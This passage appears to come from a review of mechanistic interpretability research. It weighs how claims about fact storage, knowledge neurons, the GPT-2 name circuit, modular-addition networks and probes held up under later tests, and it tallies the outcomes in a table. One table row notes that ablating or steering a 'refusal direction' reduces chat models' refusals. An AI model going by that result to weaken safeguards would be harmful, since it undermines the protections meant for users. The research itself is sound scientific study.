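The edits worked well on a dataset of false facts. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 22.2% of the time. Afterwards it did so 100% of the time on the original wording and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. The true answer was still more probable for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, down from 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by further training, also reached 100% on the original wording, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

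The team also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject, around layer 18, fairly close to where the team had found the largest effects with tracing. They took this as confirmation that facts are stored there.

### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked it for individual facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They chose 652 facts that the model could state correctly and traced each one through the feed-forward layers. ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit in layers 4 to 9. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the edits changed those facts too.

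For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect with a rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

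Part of this result comes from ROME working almost everywhere. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also used MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tried five editing problems:

- making a false answer more likely;
- making the model give the answer it had given under noise;
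- making the true answer less likely;
- making the true answer more likely;
- making the true answer more likely while the subject was still noisy, as in causal tracing.

In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most clearly when the team fine-tuned the model on the noisy subject, the task most like tracing itself. The basic result also held with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and with a different way of locating facts.

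Causal tracing may be wrong about where facts are stored, or where a fact is stored may not determine where an edit works best. Hase and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another.

Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if the fact wasn't stored there, because each layer adds its output to a running total. In an invented example, layer 17 adds 5 to the score for "Seattle", and layer 6 adds nothing to the score for either city. If an edit makes layer 6 add 8 to the score for "Paris", the model answers "Paris", although layer 17 still adds 5 to the score for "Seattle". The successful edit shows that layer 6 can control the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

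Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, support this reading more strongly. They adapted techniques for aligning language models to find the best edit at a given location. In one example, the editing evidence for a location looked strong, yet the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. ROME has a similar weakness because it searches for whatever value will produce the new answer, which makes it more like steering than patching.

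Later work supports the second reading, at least as an explanation of why editing success and tracing diverge, but it does not establish that tracing was right about where knowledge is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing two methods for locating knowledge only measures whether they agree, since neither provides an independent record of where the knowledge is. It avoids this problem by fixing the storage location before a model sees the data. It also cites a 2025 finding that targeting the parameters picked out by such methods is not what makes unlearning or editing succeed.

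The purpose of an edit may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from components that later extract it for the answer. Tracing selects components by their effect on the output. According to the paper, edits to components chosen this way might be less robust when someone extracts the fact by another route. The paper therefore also edits feed-forward layers chosen for their role in looking up the fact. For facts about athletes, it used probes to help find these layers, by predicting each athlete's sport from different layers. The probes indicated when a fact becomes available, which a measure of effects on the output could miss.

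The claim that middle feed-forward layers matter for recall, at the last token of the subject, has held. The claim that facts reside in particular middle layers now holds only on average, since tracing itself places many facts elsewhere. It is undecided whether those layers store the facts, in the sense that the information is in their weights and nowhere else. Successful edits cannot settle this, because if any middle layer can store any fact, as the team itself conjectured, an edit can succeed in a layer that did not hold the original.

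### From layers to neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues made an earlier and much more specific claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They proposed that a model's knowledge of a fact can be traced to a few neurons in its feed-forward layers. They studied BERT, looking at neurons at the position of the hidden word it had to predict.

Their method gives each neuron an attribution score. Let w be the neuron's normal value and P(x) the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value x. The method raises the value gradually from 0 to w and adds up the changes in probability along the way:

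Attr = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals P(w) − P(0). As the formula is written, then, a neuron's score on a prompt is how much setting that neuron to zero would lower the probability of the correct answer, so the search for knowledge neurons already includes an ablation.

Dai and colleagues kept neurons with high scores across several prompts for the same fact, then tested them by setting their activations to zero. The probability of the correct answer fell, while the probabilities of other words changed little. The fall is weak evidence by itself, because the method selected neurons whose removal should lower that probability. The small effect on other words is more informative, because the neurons were not selected for it.

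In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They used 1,000 sentence pairs that differed in whether a word such as "this" or "those" agreed with the next noun. In BERT, one neuron in layer 10 had high scores for "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 for "these" and "those". Setting these neurons to zero changed the probabilities of singular and plural words.

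The method therefore finds neurons for a grammatical distinction as readily as for a fact. This makes finding neurons for a fact poor evidence of a special store of factual knowledge, though those neurons may still matter. The small number of neurons is also poor evidence that a fact is stored in only a few. In the procedure Niu and colleagues followed, the researcher adjusts a threshold until two to five neurons remain, so even a fact spread over hundreds of neurons could appear to have a handful.

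Their more damaging finding was that changing the neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model produced. Meng and colleagues had found something similar when they tried a knowledge-neuron editing method on GPT-2 XL. It raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one only from 22.2% to 28.7%.

Niu and colleagues also criticised ROME, whose edits failed two kinds of test. A model edited to output "the capital of Canada is Rome" should also output "Rome is the capital of Canada", and an edit to what dentists do for a toothache should also apply to "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which link words to likely continuations, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

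The failure with synonyms is a serious problem for the idea that ROME changes what the model knows, but the failure to reverse a fact is a smaller one. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's edits work in one direction and that changing both requires two edits. A model might store "Canada's capital" and "the country whose capital is Rome" separately, so the edit could have replaced one genuine record and left the other unchanged.

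Niu and colleagues note another apparent conflict between Dai and colleagues, who placed facts in the upper layers, and Meng and colleagues, who placed them in the middle layers. However, the two teams studied different models and different tokens. Dai and colleagues examined the position where the answer appears, while Meng and colleagues examined the end of the subject's name. A fact could affect the computation at both places. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim about knowledge neurons, that a few of them can affect the probability of an answer. The experiments do not show that these neurons store a fact.

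### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the model scored "Mary" higher than "John" 99.3% of the time, and the gap between the two scores averaged 3.56.

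They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. According to their account, 26 of its attention heads carry this out, in seven groups:

| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
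| Induction heads | Produce a similar signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name mover heads fail |

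The team found most of the heads by path patching. This method replaces a head's output with the one it produces on a sentence that has three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route from that head to the final scores. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrinks, that route matters. The team started at the model's output and worked backwards, looking for heads that affected the ones they had already found.

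Some experiments tested whether the signal that "John" is a repeat carries the name itself or the position where it first occurred. Patching in a changed position from the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads apparently pass on a pointer to the first "John" instead of copying the name, a detail that does not follow from the simple description of the algorithm.

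Wang and colleagues then scored the circuit in three ways. One of these, faithfulness, compares the circuit alone with the full model. They replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences with three different names. The score gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the gap.

A circuit is complete if it and the model respond similarly when the same heads are removed from both. This means that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for any set K of heads in the circuit, where F is the average score gap, C is the circuit and M is the model. The difference was small when the team removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for sets that would make it large, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The model could evidently do without some heads that the circuit needed.

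Minimality requires every head to contribute. For each head, the team found a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. Every contribution was at least 1% of the full model's gap, though some were not much larger.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name mover heads had a score gap within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the final circuit's. The backup heads were found only because ablating all the name mover heads reduced the gap by just 5%, a case of self-repair.

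The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which ran normally in all of these tests. When the team ablated every feed-forward layer after the first, the model couldn't do the task. The original evidence alone therefore doesn't justify calling it "the whole circuit". Wang and colleagues said that the circuit failed their hardest tests and that parts of the mechanism remained unexplained.

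### How much of the 87% came from the scoring

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, evaluated the same circuit with different but equally reasonable choices:

- Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the connections outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores. With the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the score gap was larger than the full model's.
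- Replacing outputs with those from one other sentence, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores.
- Ablating at every token, instead of sparing the positions in the circuit, also gave lower scores.
- Using more sentences to calculate the averages raised the score.

The faithfulness score also depended on whether the score gaps were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's gap by the full model's. Suppose the full model has gaps of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a faithfulness of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores on their circuit.

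Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. These extremes can occur when the model's own gap is close to zero, even if the circuit does nothing unusual. But the middle half of the scores still spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model much better on average than on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing outputs with averages over other sentences about people preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to select which name. Setting outputs to zero removes that information too, so the circuit would also have to compute that a name is needed. Neither choice is wrong, but a claim about a circuit is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation. Lan and colleagues also warn that changing the output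 measure, such as from scores to probabilities, can reorder the components that seem most important.

Causal scrubbing, introduced by Chan and colleagues in 2022, is a stricter evaluation. It separates every path from input to output, so a researcher can change what travels along one path without disturbing the others. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical. Miller and colleagues left it out of their tests for this reason, so their results don't show how the circuit would do under causal scrubbing.

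The finding that these heads matter still stands. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used a different method, tracing the task through features from sparse autoencoders, and found circuits that closely agreed with the original one. But these circuits differed slightly depending on whether "Mary" or "John" came first, a distinction the original account does not make. In a related result, Miller and colleagues found consistently higher faithfulness when the subject's name came first.

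### New sentences, seeds and models

A proposed algorithm should predict how the model behaves on sentences that researchers did not use to find the algorithm. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if a model discards repeated names, it should struggle when both names occur twice. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

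The prediction succeeded, but the model still preferred the right name about 77% of the time. An algorithm that discards every repeated name would have had no name left to output. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposed a harder test with three mentions of "Mary" and two of "John". If the circuit suppresses the name that occurs most often, it should answer "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand what the model does with such sentences. In their sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happened in the original data.

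The circuit may not cover all of the model's failures on ordinary sentences either. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completes the task correctly only 79.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% is probably higher because they counted how often the model ranked "Mary" above "John", not how often it ranked "Mary" above every other word. Still, an account of how the model ranks two names doesn't explain why it sometimes outputs another word.

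Average faithfulness is also a poor measure of whether a circuit explains the model's errors, because the model picks the wrong name on so few prompts. A circuit that always picked the correct name would score very well on average but reproduce none of those errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits explain errors as well as successes by comparing the circuit's choice with the model's on each prompt. It keeps the original circuit and searches for heads to add, penalising additions that reduce agreement on prompts the model gets right.

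The narrower claim about the algorithm therefore describes an important way GPT-2 small chooses between names in the original kind of sentence, but it does not fully predict the model's behaviour when the sentence pattern changes.

Extending the claim to another model raises the question of what counts as the same circuit. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so the same function can appear in different heads even in two models with the same design and training data. He proposes comparing what components do, when they form during training, where they are, how they interact with other components, and whether they occupy a similar region of weight space.

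Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, a simple behaviour related to one of the groups in the name circuit. He used four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starting weights (seeds). He measured attention on sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training.

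Strong attention to the previous token usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. Larger models developed it earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied considerably more than the timing did, between seeds and especially between sizes, so a claim about a specific layer and head is less likely to transfer than one about a function.

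These measurements are observational, and Trott notes that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head does. A previous-token head in another model might not help identify indirect objects. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, and again found a small number of heads with direct effects on the output. But not all of those heads attended to the two names, which suggests the larger model does something more complicated.

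Traces of individual facts in GPT-J showed that the location of factual recall varies even within one model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extended tracing and ROME to Mamba, which has a different architecture, and edited several kinds of weight matrix in each layer. Such experiments can show whether the editing method works in a new architecture, but not whether both architectures store facts in corresponding places, because an edit can succeed where the fact was never stored.

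## Networks whose mechanism is known

The argument over the name circuit in GPT-2 was partly about how to score a circuit, because nobody has an independent record of what GPT-2 computes. Small networks trained on mathematical tasks are easier to check, because researchers can run them on every possible input and often trace the computation through the weights. Even so, specialists have disagreed about what some of these networks do.

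### Addition on a clock

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Such networks first memorise their training examples and only much later start to answer new ones correctly, a pattern called "grokking". The team proposed that the trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them using trigonometric identities.

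On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 4 is at 120° and 10 is at 300°. The algorithm adds them like this:

1. Replace each number with the cosine and sine of its angle. This gives (−0.5, 0.87) for 4 and (0.5, −0.87) for 10.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The cosine is (−0.5)(0.5) − (0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 0.5, and the sine is (0.87)(0.5) + (−0.5)(−0.87) ≈ 0.87. This is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock.
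3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(30° × (4 + 10 − c)). The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

The right answer scores only 0.13 higher than the next best answer. Repeating the calculation on a second circle, where each hour is 150°, and adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The trained network used five such circles, each with its own frequency.

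Some of the evidence was observational. Cosines of the predicted form explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a trigonometric formula with a single frequency. The weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

Ablations also indicated that the network relied on five frequencies. Removing any of the five from the output scores greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When the team deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. The embeddings also contained a sixth frequency that later parts of the network did not seem to use,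 so a probe on the embeddings alone would have suggested that the network used six.

The explanation also helped to account for grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the five frequencies performed on their own at earlier stages of training, and found that the network built the algorithm gradually, well before its accuracy on new sums jumped. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. But they also describe a later theory of grokking that correctly predicted two new phenomena. In this theory, a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one.

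The general account has held up. Barez and colleagues still describe the trigonometric algorithm as recovered, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) claims to explain end to end how two-layer networks learn the task using related features. Researchers disagree more about the details of individual neurons and how general the algorithm is.

### The same circles, another algorithm

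Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which combined the two numbers with equal weight. Both kinds usually placed the numbers on circles, but they seemed to add them differently.

The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which the team called the Clock. The other used an algorithm they called the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding which "slice" the midpoint is in. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, but the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

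The Pizza has a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 5 and 11, although 4 + 10 = 2 and 5 + 11 = 4. The two algorithms therefore give different scores to an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The Pizza's extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this, and the different ways in which the algorithms respond to small changes in their inputs, to tell the networks apart:

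| Measurement | What it captures | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | How similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | How little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the numbers | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also ran an intervention that deleted all but one circle from the embeddings. The network with constant attention then got every sum wrong at certain distances between the numbers, as the Pizza predicts. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

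Less targeted tests could easily have missed the difference. A probe for circles would succeed on both networks, and removing a frequency that either network relies on should harm its performance. A good fit to the output scores can also mislead. The Pizza's extra factor averages 2/π, and its square averages 1/2, so the Clock formula explains (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) ≈ 81% of the variance in a perfect Pizza's scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same figure with artificial data and concluded that explained variance alone cannot distinguish the algorithms. The original study's 95% is well above this, so its network was probably not a pure Pizza.

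Zhong and colleagues also found intermediate networks, and many that used no circles. By their strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. A correct explanation of one network is therefore weak evidence about other networks that learn the same task.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They downloaded one network of each type from the original study and examined groups of neurons with the same frequency. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed almost the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures had very similar distributions of neurons. Both of the earlier measurements sometimes failed to tell the architectures apart.

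This weakens the claim that networks with ordinary attention multiply their inputs before the neurons see them. It is less convincing as proof that all the networks run the same algorithm, because the analysis compares shapes without intervening on them, and the two architectures still differed strongly on average in gradient symmetricity. Overlap between architectures is also expected if networks can mix the two algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues reported. It is undecided whether to count them as two algorithms or as ends of a range, but networks clearly can differ greatly in how much their outputs depend on distance.

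A similar dispute concerns single neurons. Nanda and colleagues described them with second-order formulas, which contain products of sines and cosines. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, McCracken and colleagues found in 2025 that first-order formulas, without such products, fit the first layer better. The disagreement may arise partly because the first-order formulas describe a neuron's input and the second-order formulas describe its output. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. This is good evidence that the formulas capture the neurons' outputs, but not that they capture how the neurons produce them.

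### Two explanations of the same permutations

Researchers next turned to a harder task, combining permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement, and carrying out two in succession gives a third. Five cards have 120 permutations, so a network must learn the result for each of 14,400 ordered pairs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on this task and claimed to have found the algorithm it used.

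They proposed that the network turns permutations into matrices. Mathematicians can write each permutation a as a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying matrices combines permutations, which means that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network would look up the two matrices, multiply them, and score each possible answer c by the trace, or sum of diagonal entries, of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. With the most familiar 5×5 matrices, the trace counts the cards that end up where they started. The right answer therefore scores 5, and an answer that is wrong by a single swap scores 3. The trained network seemed to use a four-dimensional version of these matrices, plus a single number recording whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Modular addition is a special case, in which the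 matrices are rotations.

This claim had both kinds of support. The patterns predicted by the two versions explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and the embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number the two versions need. Deleting the part of the neurons' activations corresponding to the four-dimensional product ρ(ab) raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, again worse than guessing. Deleting the parts for ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately made no difference, as predicted. The team found similar results for seven groups of mathematical operations and two architectures, with four random seeds each.

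One result fitted less well. The four-dimensional product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons that were supposed to compute it, and another 12.1% was unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the unexplained part was a by-product of multiplying with such simple neurons. Deleting it did not harm performance.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment and reached a different explanation. They examined each neuron's input before the ReLU, which turns negative values into 0. For almost every neuron, this input took only a few distinct values, depending on which of several cosets a permutation belonged to. Each coset is a set of permutations that share some feature, such as putting a particular card in a particular place.

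A neuron can use such sets to check where a card ends up. Suppose the first permutation moves the card to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to the place being checked. The card arrives there exactly when m = n. In the team's example, one permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on the place, and the other contributes the same numbers with the opposite sign. If the places match, the two contributions cancel and the neuron stays off, so if it fires, the card is somewhere else. The ReLU also outputs zero when a mismatch gives a negative sum, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect those cases. Checking five cards in five places takes 25 such tests, which together identify every permutation without matrix multiplication.

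The original ablations could not easily have ruled out the second explanation. Whether a given card ends up in a given place is an entry in a permutation matrix, so the neurons in the second explanation contain the same ingredients as the matrices in the first. Deleting those ingredients should ruin the network's performance under either explanation. The ablations correctly showed what information the network used, but not how it computed with that information, which is where the two explanations differed.

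Stander and colleagues supported their account with both causal experiments and evidence from the weights, so the dispute was not simply between correlation and intervention. They concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even in such a simple setting.

In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed a more complete account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, which found both earlier explanations partly right. They tested their account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network. Running every input always gives a small network's accuracy, but a proof that relies on an explanation of the weights can be shorter. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proven minimum will be far below the network's real accuracy. This test is more demanding than an ablation because everything the explanation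 omits counts against it.

The outcome for the 2023 claim about matrices is therefore "narrowed". Its account of which information the network uses has lasted, but its description of the algorithm needed revision despite unusually thorough support from ablations.

### Calibrating a probe against known data

With synthetic data, researchers can also test what a probe's accuracy means. They know the process that produced the data, though not the mechanism inside the network. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) used a language model trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training example gave the program and the robot's starting and final positions, but none of the positions in between. They wanted to know whether the model had learned to track those intermediate positions.

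If the model had only stored the program, a probe might still succeed by learning what the commands do. To check, Jin and Rinard trained a second probe on the same activations, with labels from an imaginary world in which the commands had swapped meanings, so that "turn right" might mean "turn left". The imaginary world is as orderly as the real one, so a probe that does all the interpreting itself should do equally well in both. The model has learned only the real rules, so better performance on the real labels is evidence that the model did some of the interpreting.

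This is a fairer comparison than a control task, whose random labels follow no rules. Jin and Rinard proved that a positive difference must partly come from what the model learned if the alternative labels are at least as easy to predict under matching conditions. That condition holds in their case because the two worlds are symmetric.

Correcting for the probe's own contribution reversed one of the results. The programs in the training data had 6 to 10 commands, so the model had seen the robot's position after 6 to 10 steps, as the final state of some program. It had never seen the position after fewer or more steps. Small neural-network probes with one or two hidden layers did as follows:

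| Steps being predicted | Raw accuracy (%) | Advantage over the imaginary world (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | about 48 and 51 | about 12 and 15 |
| 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 | about 52 and 58 | about 4 and 7 |

After the correction, the model contributed much more to predicting the steps it had seen than the steps it had never seen. Raw accuracy had suggested the opposite.

The result depends on the choice of imaginary world. When the imaginary world only swapped left and right turns, the advantage disappeared, apparently because the robot's path was usually a mirror image of the original and the labels were very similar. Jin and Rinard warn that such a null result does not justify rejecting the claim. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary language, because someone has to know how the text would have differed under other rules. They note that it is unclear what English would look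 like if "dog" were an adverb. The method greatly strengthens the claim that the hidden steps are present in the model, but it does not test whether the model uses them to write programs.

### Planted mechanisms and larger models

Another approach is to build the mechanism into the network. Tracr (2023) compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct explanation is known from the start. But compiled weights look little like trained ones. InterpBench (2024) is meant to be more realistic, and uses networks trained to follow a chosen circuit. Researchers can then score a method by whether it finds the right components, without having to decide how faithful a circuit must be.

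The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025 includes InterpBench networks in a broader comparison of methods for finding circuits and variables. The best method for finding variables learns where they are from the effects of interventions, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better at this task than plain neurons. This is some support for searching with interventions, but most of the benchmark's models are ordinary language models whose true circuits nobody knows, so scores on them still depend on the choice of intervention and output measure.

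Success in a small or artificial network is only modest evidence that a method will work in a large one. Nanda and colleagues warn that their network solved one simple task with a single circuit, while larger models have many circuits and do much harder tasks. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work. A network built to follow one circuit may lack the backup components that made ablations misleading in GPT-2.

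Failures on small networks are more likely than successes to carry over to language models. The permutation network had 128 neurons and 14,400 possible inputs, and ablations still could not distinguish between two explanations of its algorithm. A language model has far more components that could produce the same effects, and nobody can test it on every input. A claim that a language model runs a particular algorithm therefore needs a test on which rival algorithms would give different results, as the Clock and the Pizza do for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Ablations showing only that the model uses the features the algorithm requires are not enough.

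## Counting the outcomes

The table below lists 18 of the claims described so far. The verdicts and the count are this report's own, and the claims are well-known ones, not a representative sample of the field. Four papers appear twice because each made claims at two levels that later fared differently. The evidence column gives the support for each claim, not the whole paper. Othello-GPT has one row for intervention evidence and one for probe evidence, because edits supported the claim that the model uses its board representation, while the claim about the format of that representation rested on failed linear probes.

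| Claim | Year | First evidence | Level | Most telling later test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT processes language in the order of a traditional pipeline | 2019 | Probe | Algorithm | Deleting properties from a smaller BERT suggested a different order (2020) | Undecided |
| Activations contain the correct answers to yes/no questions | 2022 | Probe | Present | Probes trained with labels still worked when planted words misled CCS (2023) | Held |
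| Logical consistency picks out the direction of a model's knowledge | 2022 | Probe | Direction | CCS found planted words instead (2023) | Overturned |
| Othello-GPT's board has no simple linear code | 2022 | Probe | Direction | Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were 99.6% accurate (2023) | Overturned |
| A model's internal state reveals whether a statement is true | 2023 | Probe | Present | The classifier failed on statements with "not" (2023) | Narrowed |
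| Activations contain the locations of places | 2023 | Probe | Present | A probe recovered locations in another model, mostly from its word embeddings (2025) | Held |
| Truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace | 2024 | Probe | Direction | The balance between the two directions changed from layer to layer (2026) | Narrowed |
| Induction heads continue repeated patterns in a small model | 2021 | Ablation | Algorithm | Larger models have a more complex mechanism with the same core | Held |
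| A few neurons store a fact | 2021 | Ablation | Place | Changing the neurons had a limited effect on the word produced (2024) | Narrowed |
| Middle feed-forward layers matter for recalling facts | 2022 | Patching | Used | Tracing in a second model agreed on average (2023) | Held |
| Facts are stored in those layers | 2022 | Patching, editing | Place | Tracing placed many individual facts elsewhere (2023) | Narrowed |
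| 26 heads choose a name by discarding repeated ones | 2022 | Patching | Algorithm | The circuit's score depended heavily on the kind of ablation (2024) | Narrowed |
| Othello-GPT uses its board to choose moves | 2022 | Editing activations | Used | Other teams' edits also changed the moves (2023) | Held |
| Models use truth directions to judge statements | 2023 | Patching, steering | Used | Steering moved three other models towards true answers (2026) | Held |
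| A small network adds numbers as angles | 2023 | Ablation | Algorithm | Later studies disputed details of the neurons, but not the angles | Held |
| A small network combines permutations by multiplying matrices | 2023 | Ablation | Algorithm | A third account found this one and its rival partly right (2024) | Narrowed |
| Chat models use a refusal direction | 2024 | Ablation, steering | Used | Other teams repeated both interventions (2025–2026) | Held |
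| No other direction controls refusal | 2024 | Ablation, steering | Direction | Nearly independent directions also reduced refusals (2025) | Overturned |

### Overall, and level by level

Excluding the undecided claim, six of the 11 intervention-backed claims held (55%), compared with two of the six probe-only claims (33%). The odds of holding were 2.4 times as high for intervention-backed claims (6 to 5, versus 2 to 4). This is weak evidence of a real difference, because randomly assigning the eight "held" verdicts among the 17 decided claims would give the probe-only group two or fewer about 37% of the time.

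The lead also disappears once one compares claims of the same level.

| Level | Probe-only claims that held | Intervention-backed claims that held |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | 2 of 3 | No claims |
| The information is used | No claims | 4 of 4 |
| It sits in one place or direction | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A stated algorithm computes it | None decided | 2 of 4 |

Only the third level has decided claims of both kinds, and none of those decided claims held. At that level, two of the three probe-only claims and one of the three intervention-backed claims were overturned, but a difference of one claim means little.

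Interventions lead overall because of the second level, where all four claims were tested with interventions and held. Probes have no entries there because a probe can't show that a model uses the information it detects. Without that level, two of seven intervention claims held (29%), compared with two of six probe claims (33%).

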